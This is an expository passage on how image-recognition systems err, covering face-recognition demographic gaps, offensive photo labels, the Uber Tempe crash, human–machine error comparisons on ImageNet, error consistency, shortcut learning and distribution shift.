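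Yet NIST also said that most algorithms did show differences, and a buyer gets one algorithm, which may not be the best one in the study. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, relays NIST's finding that African American women had more false positives in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. Not every algorithm had this fault, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. The study is therefore good evidence that such differences are avoidable and that buyers should check a system for them before buying it.

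The harm from a false match depends on how the system is used. On a phone, a false match lets a stranger in. In a search for a suspect, it can lead to an innocent person being accused. Some investigators set the match threshold to zero, so the program always returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50. Grother and colleagues point out that differences in the software's false positive rate then no longer matter, because every search for a person who isn't in the database returns 50 wrong faces, and the outcome depends on the person who reviews them.

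Since 2017 NIST had given developers figures on these differences to encourage them to fix the problem, but developers who entered its tests also had a strong incentive to focus on lowering false negatives overall. In 2019 NIST said it planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards roughly equal false positive rates. The NIST table, last updated in March 2025, lists each algorithm's highest and lowest false positive rates across groups defined by five regions, five age bands and two sexes. Buyers can therefore see the gap between the best and worst groups, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

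### Offensive labels

An error rate gives every mistake the same weight, even when it is calculated separately for each group. In 2015 two photo services made mistakes that were probably rare but did a great deal of harm.

Flickr introduced automatic tags in May 2015. Griffin (2015), in *Flickr's auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes*, described a picture of a black man that the software tagged "ape" and "animal", and a picture of a gate at the Dachau concentration camp that it tagged "jungle gym". Most tags were correct, and ordinary mistakes, such as calling a motorbike a bicycle, were often understandable. Flickr acknowledged the errors, said it was working on a fix and told users that deleting wrong tags would improve the software. It also removed some of the tags from the software's vocabulary, according to Privacy International's *Image recognition software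 fails at automated tagging*.

At the end of June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both black, as "gorillas". The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) quotes a Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, who mentioned obscured faces and the different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting. Zunger added that the software had once labelled people of all races as dogs, for similar reasons. Two former employees later told The New York Times, in *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), that the training collection contained too few photographs of black people and that Google had not asked enough employees to try the product before its release.

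These accounts are compatible, but nobody has published the numbers needed to test them. Flickr had also tagged a white woman as an ape. Without knowing how many photographs of black and white people each service had processed, and how many it had mislabelled, an outsider can't calculate how much more often the services made this mistake with black people. Whatever the rates, the same wrong label was a much graver insult to Alciné than to a white user, because racists have compared black people to apes for centuries.

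Standard accuracy measures give every error the same weight. In the ImageNet contest, labeling a terrier as another breed counted as one error, and so would labeling a person as a gorilla. Very rare errors also barely affect average accuracy. Suppose a program gives an offensive label to one photograph in ten million. That lowers its accuracy by 0.00001 percentage points, and a test on 100,000 photographs has a 99% chance of including no such cases. But Google Photos had 500 million users by January 2018. If each had stored 1,000 photographs, the program would have produced 50,000 offensive labels.

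More ordinary testing could not practically have ruled this out. To be 95% confident that such an error occurs in fewer than one in ten million photographs, a company would have to check about 30 million and find none. It takes much less work to decide in advance which confusions would be intolerable, then collect pictures likely to cause them. Google later seems to have done something closer to this. According to The New York Times, Google found in internal testing that a Nest home-security camera mistook some black people for animals, and corrected the fault before the feature reached customers.

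Google removed the label from Google Photos. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 pictures. The service readily found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked, but they no longer did when The New York Times tested the service with 44 images in 2023. Apple's photo search also failed to find most primates in that test. Forty-four images are too few to measure an accuracy rate, but enough to detect a rule that blocks every picture of a gorilla.

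Blocking the label is like setting an infinitely high threshold for it. Google Photos could no longer label a person a gorilla, but it also missed every real gorilla. A Google spokesman said the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". That was a sensible choice for a photo album, since users seldom need to find apes in one. Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at Google after the incident, supported it. But blocking the label also prevented anyone outside the company from telling whether the underlying software had improved.

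### Six seconds in Tempe

All these systems could be judged one picture at a time, but a self-driving car has to track things as they move, and its errors can accumulate from one moment to the next.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's records to reconstruct what the software did.

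| Seconds before impact | What the software labelled her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, though partly in the car's lane |
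| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but Uber's software kept changing its label for her. Whenever it gave an object a new label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. A program needs at least two positions to work out an object's direction and speed, so the software repeatedly started again with one and treated Herzberg as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to make a prediction, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, but Herzberg was walking across it.

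The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her an expected destination, because it gave pedestrians one only when they were near a crossing. It might still have predicted her path from her speed if it had kept the pedestrian label on her for long enough.

"Bicycle" was an understandable label for a woman pushing a bicycle. A test that scored each label separately might have counted it as half right, and would not have revealed that switching between labels made the car's software discard its record of where she had been. The labels in the table came from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so the crash was not strictly a failure to interpret photographs, but the same fault could occur in any system that names objects before predicting their movements.

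With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency but took no action for one second, during which the car travelled about 60 feet. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software then sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently, since it was designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

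Google had accepted false alarms to avoid misses. Uber did the opposite, even though a miss could kill, and relied on the operator to catch what the system missed. According to the NTSB, the operator looked down towards her phone 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up only about a second before the impact. Her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times. Fitts and colleagues had warned about this kind of inattention in 1951.

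The investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing causes. In a later reconstruction, a police officer driving slowly towards the site could see a person dressed like Herzberg from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have taken nearly ten seconds to cover at its speed that night. The officer knew what to look for, but even half that distance would have given an attentive driver time to brake.

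Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was in control, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and calculated that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well Volvo's system would have performed.

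After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable. It also kept Volvo's braking system switched on. Uber told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019), but this is the company's own estimate for the one case its engineers already knew they had to fix.

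## How did machine errors differ from human errors on the same pictures?

Google's figures for Street View cover only a machine, so they can't show how many of the same faces a person would have missed. Comparing the two requires giving people and a machine the same pictures under the same rules. Russakovsky and colleagues did this in 2014 with the ImageNet contest's test pictures, allowing both sides five guesses per picture. The machine was GoogLeNet, the convolutional network that won that year's contest.

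People need preparation to take this test, because every answer must come from the contest's list of 1,000 labels. Andrej Karpathy, one of the paper's authors, wrote a web page that showed a test picture next to the whole list. The page gave 13 example pictures for each label and grouped similar labels together, such as all the motor vehicles. The annotator scrolled through the list or searched it by typing, then clicked on five labels.

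Untrained people found it extremely hard to label the pictures. Their most common mistake was to overlook the right label because they didn't know it was an option. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore relied on two people who had practised.

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures | 500 | 100 |
| Test pictures | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
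| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same pictures | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The annotators averaged about one picture a minute, or 25 hours for 1,500 pictures. Some pictures took moments, while identifying a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take several minutes of concentration.

The first annotator beat GoogLeNet by 1.7 percentage points. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that a labeller only as good as the network would have about a 2% chance of leading by that much through luck. Their calculation treated the two results as coming from separate sets of pictures, but both came from the same set, and a test that accounts for this puts the chance at about 1%. The first annotator was therefore very probably better than GoogLeNet.

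The second annotator made twice as many errors as GoogLeNet. Nearly half of the annotator's errors came from failing to consider the right label. Without those, the annotator's error rate would have been about 6%, close to GoogLeNet's. The human score on this test therefore depended heavily on how well the annotator had learned the list of labels.

### What each got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues then judged what had caused the first annotator's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 on the same pictures. The result is an early *error profile*, a description of the kinds of mistakes a system makes, how often it makes each, and which images or people they affect.

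| Cause | GoogLeNet's errors | Annotator's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 24 (24%) | 12 (16%) |
| Wrong official label | about 5 | about 5 |
| Small or thin object | 22 (21%) | 0 |
| Photo filter | 13 (13%) | 0 |
| Abstract depiction | 6 (6%) | 0 |
| Similar species or breeds | 7 (7%) | 28 (37%) |
| Didn't know the label existed | – | 18 (24%) |
| Too few example pictures | – | 4 (5%) |

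The small objects included a pair of sunglasses on a standing person and an ant on a stem. The annotator could use the surroundings to identify such things. For example, a few barely visible feathers beside someone's hand are probably a quill, because people hold quills. The abstract depictions included a computer-drawn scorpion and the shadow of a child on a swing. GoogLeNet also had more trouble than the annotator with extreme close-ups, rotated pictures, collages, and objects that were easiest to identify by the writing on them, such as a plain container marked "face powder".

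The figure for filters, which change a photograph's colours and contrast, is weaker evidence than the others because Russakovsky and colleagues reported how many misclassified pictures had a filter, but not how many of all 1,500 pictures did. But only one of the annotator's 76 errors involved a filtered picture, and the researchers didn't attribute that error to the filter. If filters were about that rare in the whole set, chance would produce far fewer than the 13 filtered pictures found among GoogLeNet's errors.

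The last three rows account for 50 of the annotator's 76 errors, and most of those came from a lack of knowledge. A person who mistakes one terrier for another has usually seen the dog clearly. With only 13 examples, the annotator might also reject the label "kelpie" for a brown dog because every kelpie in the examples was black. GoogLeNet, which had learned from more than a thousand pictures of a typical category, rarely got breeds wrong.

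Machines did better on natural things than on manufactured ones. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result any entry from 2012 to 2014 achieved in each category and adjusted for how large the objects appeared. Accuracy was 97.0% for natural categories and 92.8% for man-made ones. The hardest categories for the machines included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants, which adults have little trouble recognizing.

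### How far the errors overlapped

Error rates of 5.1% and 6.8% don't reveal whether the annotator and GoogLeNet failed on the same pictures. For that, Russakovsky and colleagues counted the four possible outcomes:

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator right | 1,352 | 72 |
| Annotator wrong | 46 | 30 |

If someone could always choose the right answer when either the person or the machine gave it, only the 30 pictures in the bottom right corner would be errors. That is 2.0%, less than half the error rate of the better of the two alone. In practice, no one knows in advance which is right, so a way of dividing the work can approach 2.0% but not reach it.

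Even so, the two shared 30 errors, when they would have shared only about 5 (1,500 × 5.1% × 6.8%) if their errors had been independent. Some pictures were evidently hard for both, but the test probably produced some of the overlap. When a picture shows ten objects and only one counts, a person or a machine may list five and miss the right one. Wrong official labels and crowded pictures caused about 17 of the annotator's errors, so they could explain up to 17 of the 30 shared errors. The remaining 13 would still be more than twice the number expected by chance.

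A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* puts this on a scale. It compares how often two labellers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

1. The annotator and GoogLeNet were both right or both wrong on 1,382 of 1,500 pictures, so the observed agreement is 0.921.
2. By chance, both would be right on 0.949 × 0.932 of the pictures and both wrong on 0.051 × 0.068. The sum is 0.888.
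3. Kappa is (0.921 − 0.888) ÷ (1 − 0.888), or about 0.30.

A kappa of 1 means that two labellers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their failures overlap only as much as chance predicts. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain the values in between in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two labellers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's success or failure on some share of the pictures while they succeed or fail independently on the rest, kappa is the share copied. Since the annotator and GoogLeNet were almost equally accurate, their errors overlapped about as much as if GoogLeNet had copied the annotator's result on three pictures in ten.

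Klein and colleagues advise against using kappa when accuracy is above 90%, as it was here, because kappa then depends on very few errors. A standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for kappa in this comparison.

Agreement between the two annotators was no higher than this kappa of 0.30. Of the 204 pictures they both labelled, both missed 5, the first alone missed 6, and the second alone missed 19. That gives a kappa of about 0.23, and the second annotator's kappa with GoogLeNet was about 0.25. With only 204 pictures, the true kappa between the two people could be anywhere from nearly zero to more than 0.4. The 2014 data therefore can't show that a person's errors overlapped less with GoogLeNet's than with another person's, though the causes of human and machine errors were plainly different.

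On those 204 pictures, always choosing the better of the two annotators' answers would have left an error of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet alone. A second annotator could thus have removed about as many of the first annotator's errors as GoogLeNet could, but would have taken far longer, at a minute per picture.

### The claim to have passed people

A few months later, a team at Microsoft reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the contest's full set of test pictures, using the combined predictions of six networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71%. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, the team (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) called the combined result the first published one to surpass human-level performance on the contest.

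"Human-level performance" meant the first annotator's error rate of 5.1%. The 0.16-point difference between machine and annotator is about two pictures in 1,500, and a different random sample of 1,500 could easily have moved the annotator's error rate by a percentage point in either direction. The result therefore shows only that the machines roughly matched one well-practised person.

Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still made obvious errors with everyday objects in cases that were trivial for people. Their system could name a coucal, which most people would recognise only as a bird, but it was wrong on 49% of letter openers, 38% of spotlights and 36% of restaurants. For one picture labelled "spotlight", its five guesses were an acoustic guitar, a stage, a microphone, an electric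 guitar and a banjo, all of which would be sensible guesses for a concert scene.

The new system also did worse in some categories than the same team's 2014 contest entry, even though its average error was lower than that entry's 8.06%. It made fewer errors in 824 of the 1,000 categories, the same number in 127, and more in 49. Some of those increases may be due to chance, since each category had only about a hundred test pictures. Still, someone who needed a system for one of the 49 would have had reason to test the new version before switching.

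### The mistakes left in 2022

By 2022 the best programs gave ImageNet's official label on their first guess about 90% of the time, and it was no longer clear how many of the remaining mismatches were real errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every error that two leading programs made on a large set of the pictures. Earlier reviewers had listed several acceptable labels for many of these pictures, so either "apple" or "strawberry" counted as correct when both were present.

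A network with three billion weights, ViT-3B, still gave 676 answers that were not on the lists. Five reviewers checked them and struck out 298 because the answer was right or unclear, or the official label was faulty. In one case, the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found the same car model with the same number plate design.

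That left 378 mistakes. The panel called 40.7% of them "major", meaning that a person who understood the labels would find the answer obviously wrong, such as calling a tray of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing two similar breeds of dog was a minor mistake. The second program, Greedy Soups, was more accurate, with 249 mistakes. It made fewer major ones, about 89 compared with 155, but they were still 35.7% of its total.

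Vasudevan and colleagues also sorted ViT-3B's mistakes by type:

- **Similar things (64.0%).** The network confused two related species or objects.
- **Something not on the list (14.3%).** A chinchilla, for which ImageNet has no label, became a hamster.
- **Misleading surroundings (13.8%).** The network reported a desktop computer on a desk that held only a screen and a mouse.
- **Unusual examples (7.9%).** The object was an odd-looking member of its category and resembled something else.

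Confusions between similar things caused only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors in 2014. GoogLeNet was allowed five guesses per picture, so it could list five kinds of terrier, whereas ViT-3B was allowed only one. The low figure therefore doesn't show that later programs were worse at telling species apart.

For some of the strangest mistakes, the panel looked up the most similar pictures in the network's training data. ViT-3B had called a hammer a shovel. The hammer was standing upright outdoors, and the ten most similar training pictures all showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

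The panel could compare both programs with the best of several people who had labelled 1,000 of the pictures in an earlier study. Each program and person had one guess per picture.

| Accuracy | All | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Both programs were ahead overall because they did better on organisms. The best person's lead over Greedy Soups on objects was about one picture, so it may be luck. The large gap on organisms is consistent with the first annotator's difficulty with breeds in 2014.

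The panel examined only answers that disagreed with the accepted labels, so it could not find pictures that the program and the label got wrong in the same way. Which answers counted as "obviously wrong" also depended on the judgement of five researchers, though they published their ratings for others to check.

The panel also put together 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong programs had made major mistakes. ViT-3B scores zero on this set because the panel started from its mistakes. Among the programs not used in the selection, the best got 42 right. Most older and weaker ones, as far back as the Toronto network of 2012, got between 10 and 25. Programs from ten years earlier, though much worse overall, therefore got some pictures right that the best programs of 2022 got wrong.

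### Error consistency

So few errors remained on ordinary photographs that researchers comparing people and machines turned to harder pictures. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argued that two systems can reach the same accuracy in very different ways, but that systems that work alike should at least fail on the same pictures. They measured this by applying Cohen's kappa to right and wrong answers, and called the result *error consistency*.

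Ten people saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 labels, such as "car" or "dog". Geirhos and colleagues gave the same pictures to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Some pictures were line drawings or black silhouettes. Others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and on these the results were stark:

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
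| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and the 2012 Toronto network | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network | 0.068 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain | 0.711 |

The networks failed on much the same pictures as one another, but their errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would predict. Greater accuracy on ImageNet had made the networks' errors more like people's on silhouettes, but not on these pictures or on line drawings. A design inspired by the brain did not help either.

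The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks of different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Running a second network was therefore a poor way to catch the first one's errors, because the second would usually fail on the same pictures. A person's errors were far less like a network's, so a person offered a more independent check.

Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the measure, because two labellers can't fail on all the same pictures if one is much more accurate than the other. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. Two labellers with those scores could agree on at most 79% of pictures, and chance agreement would be 52%, so their kappa couldn't exceed (0.79 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.56. If one labeller makes no errors, kappa is zero however the other performs. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision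 variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least some of the low agreement that Geirhos and colleagues reported to such differences in accuracy.

Klein and colleagues tested how much of the finding holds once uncertainty is taken into account. They reanalysed *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), a larger study of the same kind that covered 52 networks and 17 ways of altering pictures. People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them, but the ranking of the networks was much less certain because the uncertainty ranges for neighbouring networks overlapped. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 pictures per comparison, which is more than many published comparisons used, and ideally choosing pictures that labellers get right about three times in four.

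### Have machine errors become more human?

Machine errors have since become somewhat more like human errors. *LAION-C* (2025), a test built from distorted pictures for models trained on huge web collections, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. Most of these are well above the 2020 values, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the pictures differ.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, narrowed the gap by blurring the pictures before giving them to the machine. Blurring raised an open version of CLIP's kappa with people from 0.28 to 0.37 without any retraining. The previous record, 0.31, belonged to Imagen, a model built to generate pictures, and some researchers had thought that learning to generate pictures made its errors more human. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also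 shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. People who see a picture for a fifth of a second don't take in much fine detail either. Some of the difference between human and machine errors on this test therefore arose because the machines used detail that the people didn't take in.

Multimodal models still agree with people less than people agree with one another. In *HumanVQA* (2026), the best of 20 models reached a kappa of about 0.4 with the consensus of a group of people, while a single participant reached 0.51 or 0.63 with the others, depending on when the question appeared. When participants saw the picture only briefly, their agreement with one another fell to between 0.37 and 0.39, so human errors are less predictable after a glimpse.

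More accurate models don't reliably make errors that are more like people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) covers tests of grouping, the way people see separate shapes as belonging together. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, was more accurate than people, but its successes and failures correlated at only 0.53 with how hard people found each item. For Claude Opus 4.6, a multimodal model from Anthropic, the correlation was 0.81. Among ten human observers, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs, so "the human error pattern" is an average over people who often disagree.

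Kappa also leaves out what the wrong answer was, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If a person calls a wolf a dog and a machine calls it a teapot, kappa counts that as agreement because both were wrong. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) reports that people and models often failed on the same questions about whether a scene made sense in three dimensions, but rarely gave the same wrong answer. Someone comparing two answers can tell that at least one is wrong only if they differ, so a shared mistake would go unnoticed.

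## Why did accurate systems fail on images people find easy?

ViT-3B probably misclassified a hammer as a shovel because of the hammer's surroundings. If the shovels in a network's training pictures are usually in gardens and the hammers aren't, the network can reduce its training error by using either the garden or the shape of the blade to identify shovels. A test won't reveal that the network is relying on the garden if the shovels in the test pictures are in gardens too.

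Researchers call a cue a *shortcut* when it appears with the right label in the training pictures but isn't what the label means. Shortcuts explain many, but not all, failures on easy images.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues had people and four ImageNet-trained networks label pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They told the human participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

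| | Answers that matched the shape | Answers that matched the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| Toronto network (2012) | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The table leaves out answers that matched neither, which were common because many of the pictures were hard for people and networks alike.

Texture is a good clue to an elephant, but the networks probably made so little use of the outline because ImageNet rarely requires it. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of up to 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of a cat, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

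Geirhos and colleagues then removed the texture shortcut by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly kept the outlines but made texture useless as a guide to the label. When retrained and tested on these pictures, the small-patch network scored only 10.0%, while a ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. On the cat-and-elephant pictures, 81% of the retrained ResNet-50's answers now matched the shape. So the design of a convolutional network does not force it to rely on texture.

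The retrained network was also more accurate on images with noise and most other distortions, though not blur. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with one guess per picture, fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture and then on only ordinary ones brought it back up to 76.7%.

### Recognising the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a shortcut that could harm patients. The researchers trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on new X-rays from both and from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a neural network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives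 1.

The network trained on pneumonia X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. On X-rays from Indiana, which were not in its training data, it scored 0.815. If the 0.931 had reflected how well it recognised pneumonia, its scores for the two hospitals separately should not have been so much lower.

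The explanation is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the X-rays with that label but only 20% of the rest. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one has an AUC of 0.861.

A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. But most small regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify its source, so cropping out the marker wouldn't have solved the problem.

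To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from:

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the shortcut grew stronger, the network scored higher on images from where it was trained and lower on images from elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the last column is imprecise, but gaps of more than 0.2 are too large to come from having so few cases.

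Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the danger. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network identified the department correctly for every test X-ray. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could also use the type of scanner as a shortcut.

### The tank legend

Lecturers have long illustrated this danger with a story about the US Army. A neural network learns to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks and passes its tests. Then someone notices that all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

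The story of a neural network that was trained to detect tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions published since 1992, and they disagree about almost every detail, including the decade, which photographs were sunny, and whether the network was looking for tanks or telling American tanks from Soviet ones. None can be traced to a report of the experiment.

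The story of the tank detector probably began with a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He had suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nothing suggests that anyone confirmed his explanation.

In 1962 and 1963 Philco, the maker of the P-Picker, worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, and Fredkin may have heard of this project. The project's published account describes no such failure, and the engineers already used a processing step that removed overall brightness. The Army then classified the results, so the engineers couldn't publish anything that might have stopped the rumour.

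A newer story describes a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. The network existed, but its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. The X-ray study is a better example than either story because nobody planned the shortcut and its numbers are public.

Multimodal models rely less on texture than the networks of 2018 did. In work presented in 2025, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found that these models often relied more on shape than the image networks inside them did. Rewording the question could move the share of shape answers from 49% to 72%, but no model came near the 96% recorded for people.

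Learning from text has also given these models a new shortcut, knowledge of what things usually look like. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered images of familiar things and asked leading models to count features, such as the stripes on an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe added. The models were right 17% of the time on average and tended to give the usual number, which for the logo is three.

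### Fresh photographs of the same things

An X-ray from another hospital is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the images used to train or test a system and those it is later used on. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make this shift as small as possible. They repeated the procedure used to collect ImageNet's test pictures, taking 10,000 new photographs from about the same years from Flickr and paying Mechanical Turk workers to check them.

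Every network did worse on the new set, ImageNetV2, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's first-guess accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its loss in top-5 accuracy equaled about five years of progress.

Luck can't explain a drop this large, since with 10,000 pictures it would rarely move a score by more than a point. Another suspect was overuse of the old test. Researchers had been adjusting their networks to it for years, so perhaps the networks had become good at those particular pictures. In that case the newest networks, which came after the most adjusting, should have lost the most. They tended to lose slightly less. Accuracy on the new pictures closely followed the formula

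new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points,

so a point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. They could restore the old scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate photographs.

The researchers had tried to keep the new test set from being harder than ImageNet by matching the two sets on the share of workers who accepted each picture's label. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed how noise in that share could let harder pictures in. Suppose six in ten people would accept a doubtful photograph as a throne. If ten workers vote, there is about a one in six chance that at least eight will accept it, and it then enters the new set treated as if it were as clear as a much clearer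 picture. Chance also lowers the scores of some clear pictures, but the candidates from Flickr probably included more doubtful pictures than ImageNet did, so the errors didn't cancel out.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers look at each picture again. On average, 85.2% of workers accepted an old picture's label and 80.7% accepted a new one's. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

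If the pictures are harder, we might expect people to lose accuracy too. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five trained people label 1,000 pictures from each set and accepted any label that correctly described something in the picture.

| | Original pictures | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate person on the originals | 97.3% | 96.5% |
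| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Network trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |

None of the five people's scores changed by more than a point, while the networks' scores fell by five to eight points. The five had helped write the paper and had studied the labels at length, so they don't represent the public. Still, the two findings are consistent. The new pictures are probably a little less clear, which barely affects a practised person's score but lowers a network's considerably.

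### Chairs on their backs

ObjectNet tested systems on photographs that differed much more from their training images. Web collections contain few pictures of a chair lying on its back or a teapot in the bathroom, because people rarely post them. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph things in their own homes, following instructions in an app on which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera.

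On ObjectNet pictures of the 113 kinds of object that ImageNet also covers, networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. In a small trial, seven people correctly named the objects in ObjectNet pictures about 95% of the time. For each kind of object, one network's accuracy was about 15 points higher with the best background than with the worst. The gap was also 15 points for camera angle, and 20 for rotation. Retraining the network's last layer on 64 ObjectNet pictures of each kind raised its accuracy only from 29% to 50%.

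Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many pictures showed several objects, while the networks had learned from pictures that usually showed one. When Borji cropped the pictures to the labelled object, accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points overall, and from 27% to 70% on bananas. But Borji's scores for whole pictures were lower than those Barbu and colleagues had reported, so cropping recovered only 10 to 15 points of the published loss in accuracy. Even on generous assumptions, a gap of at least 15 points remained.

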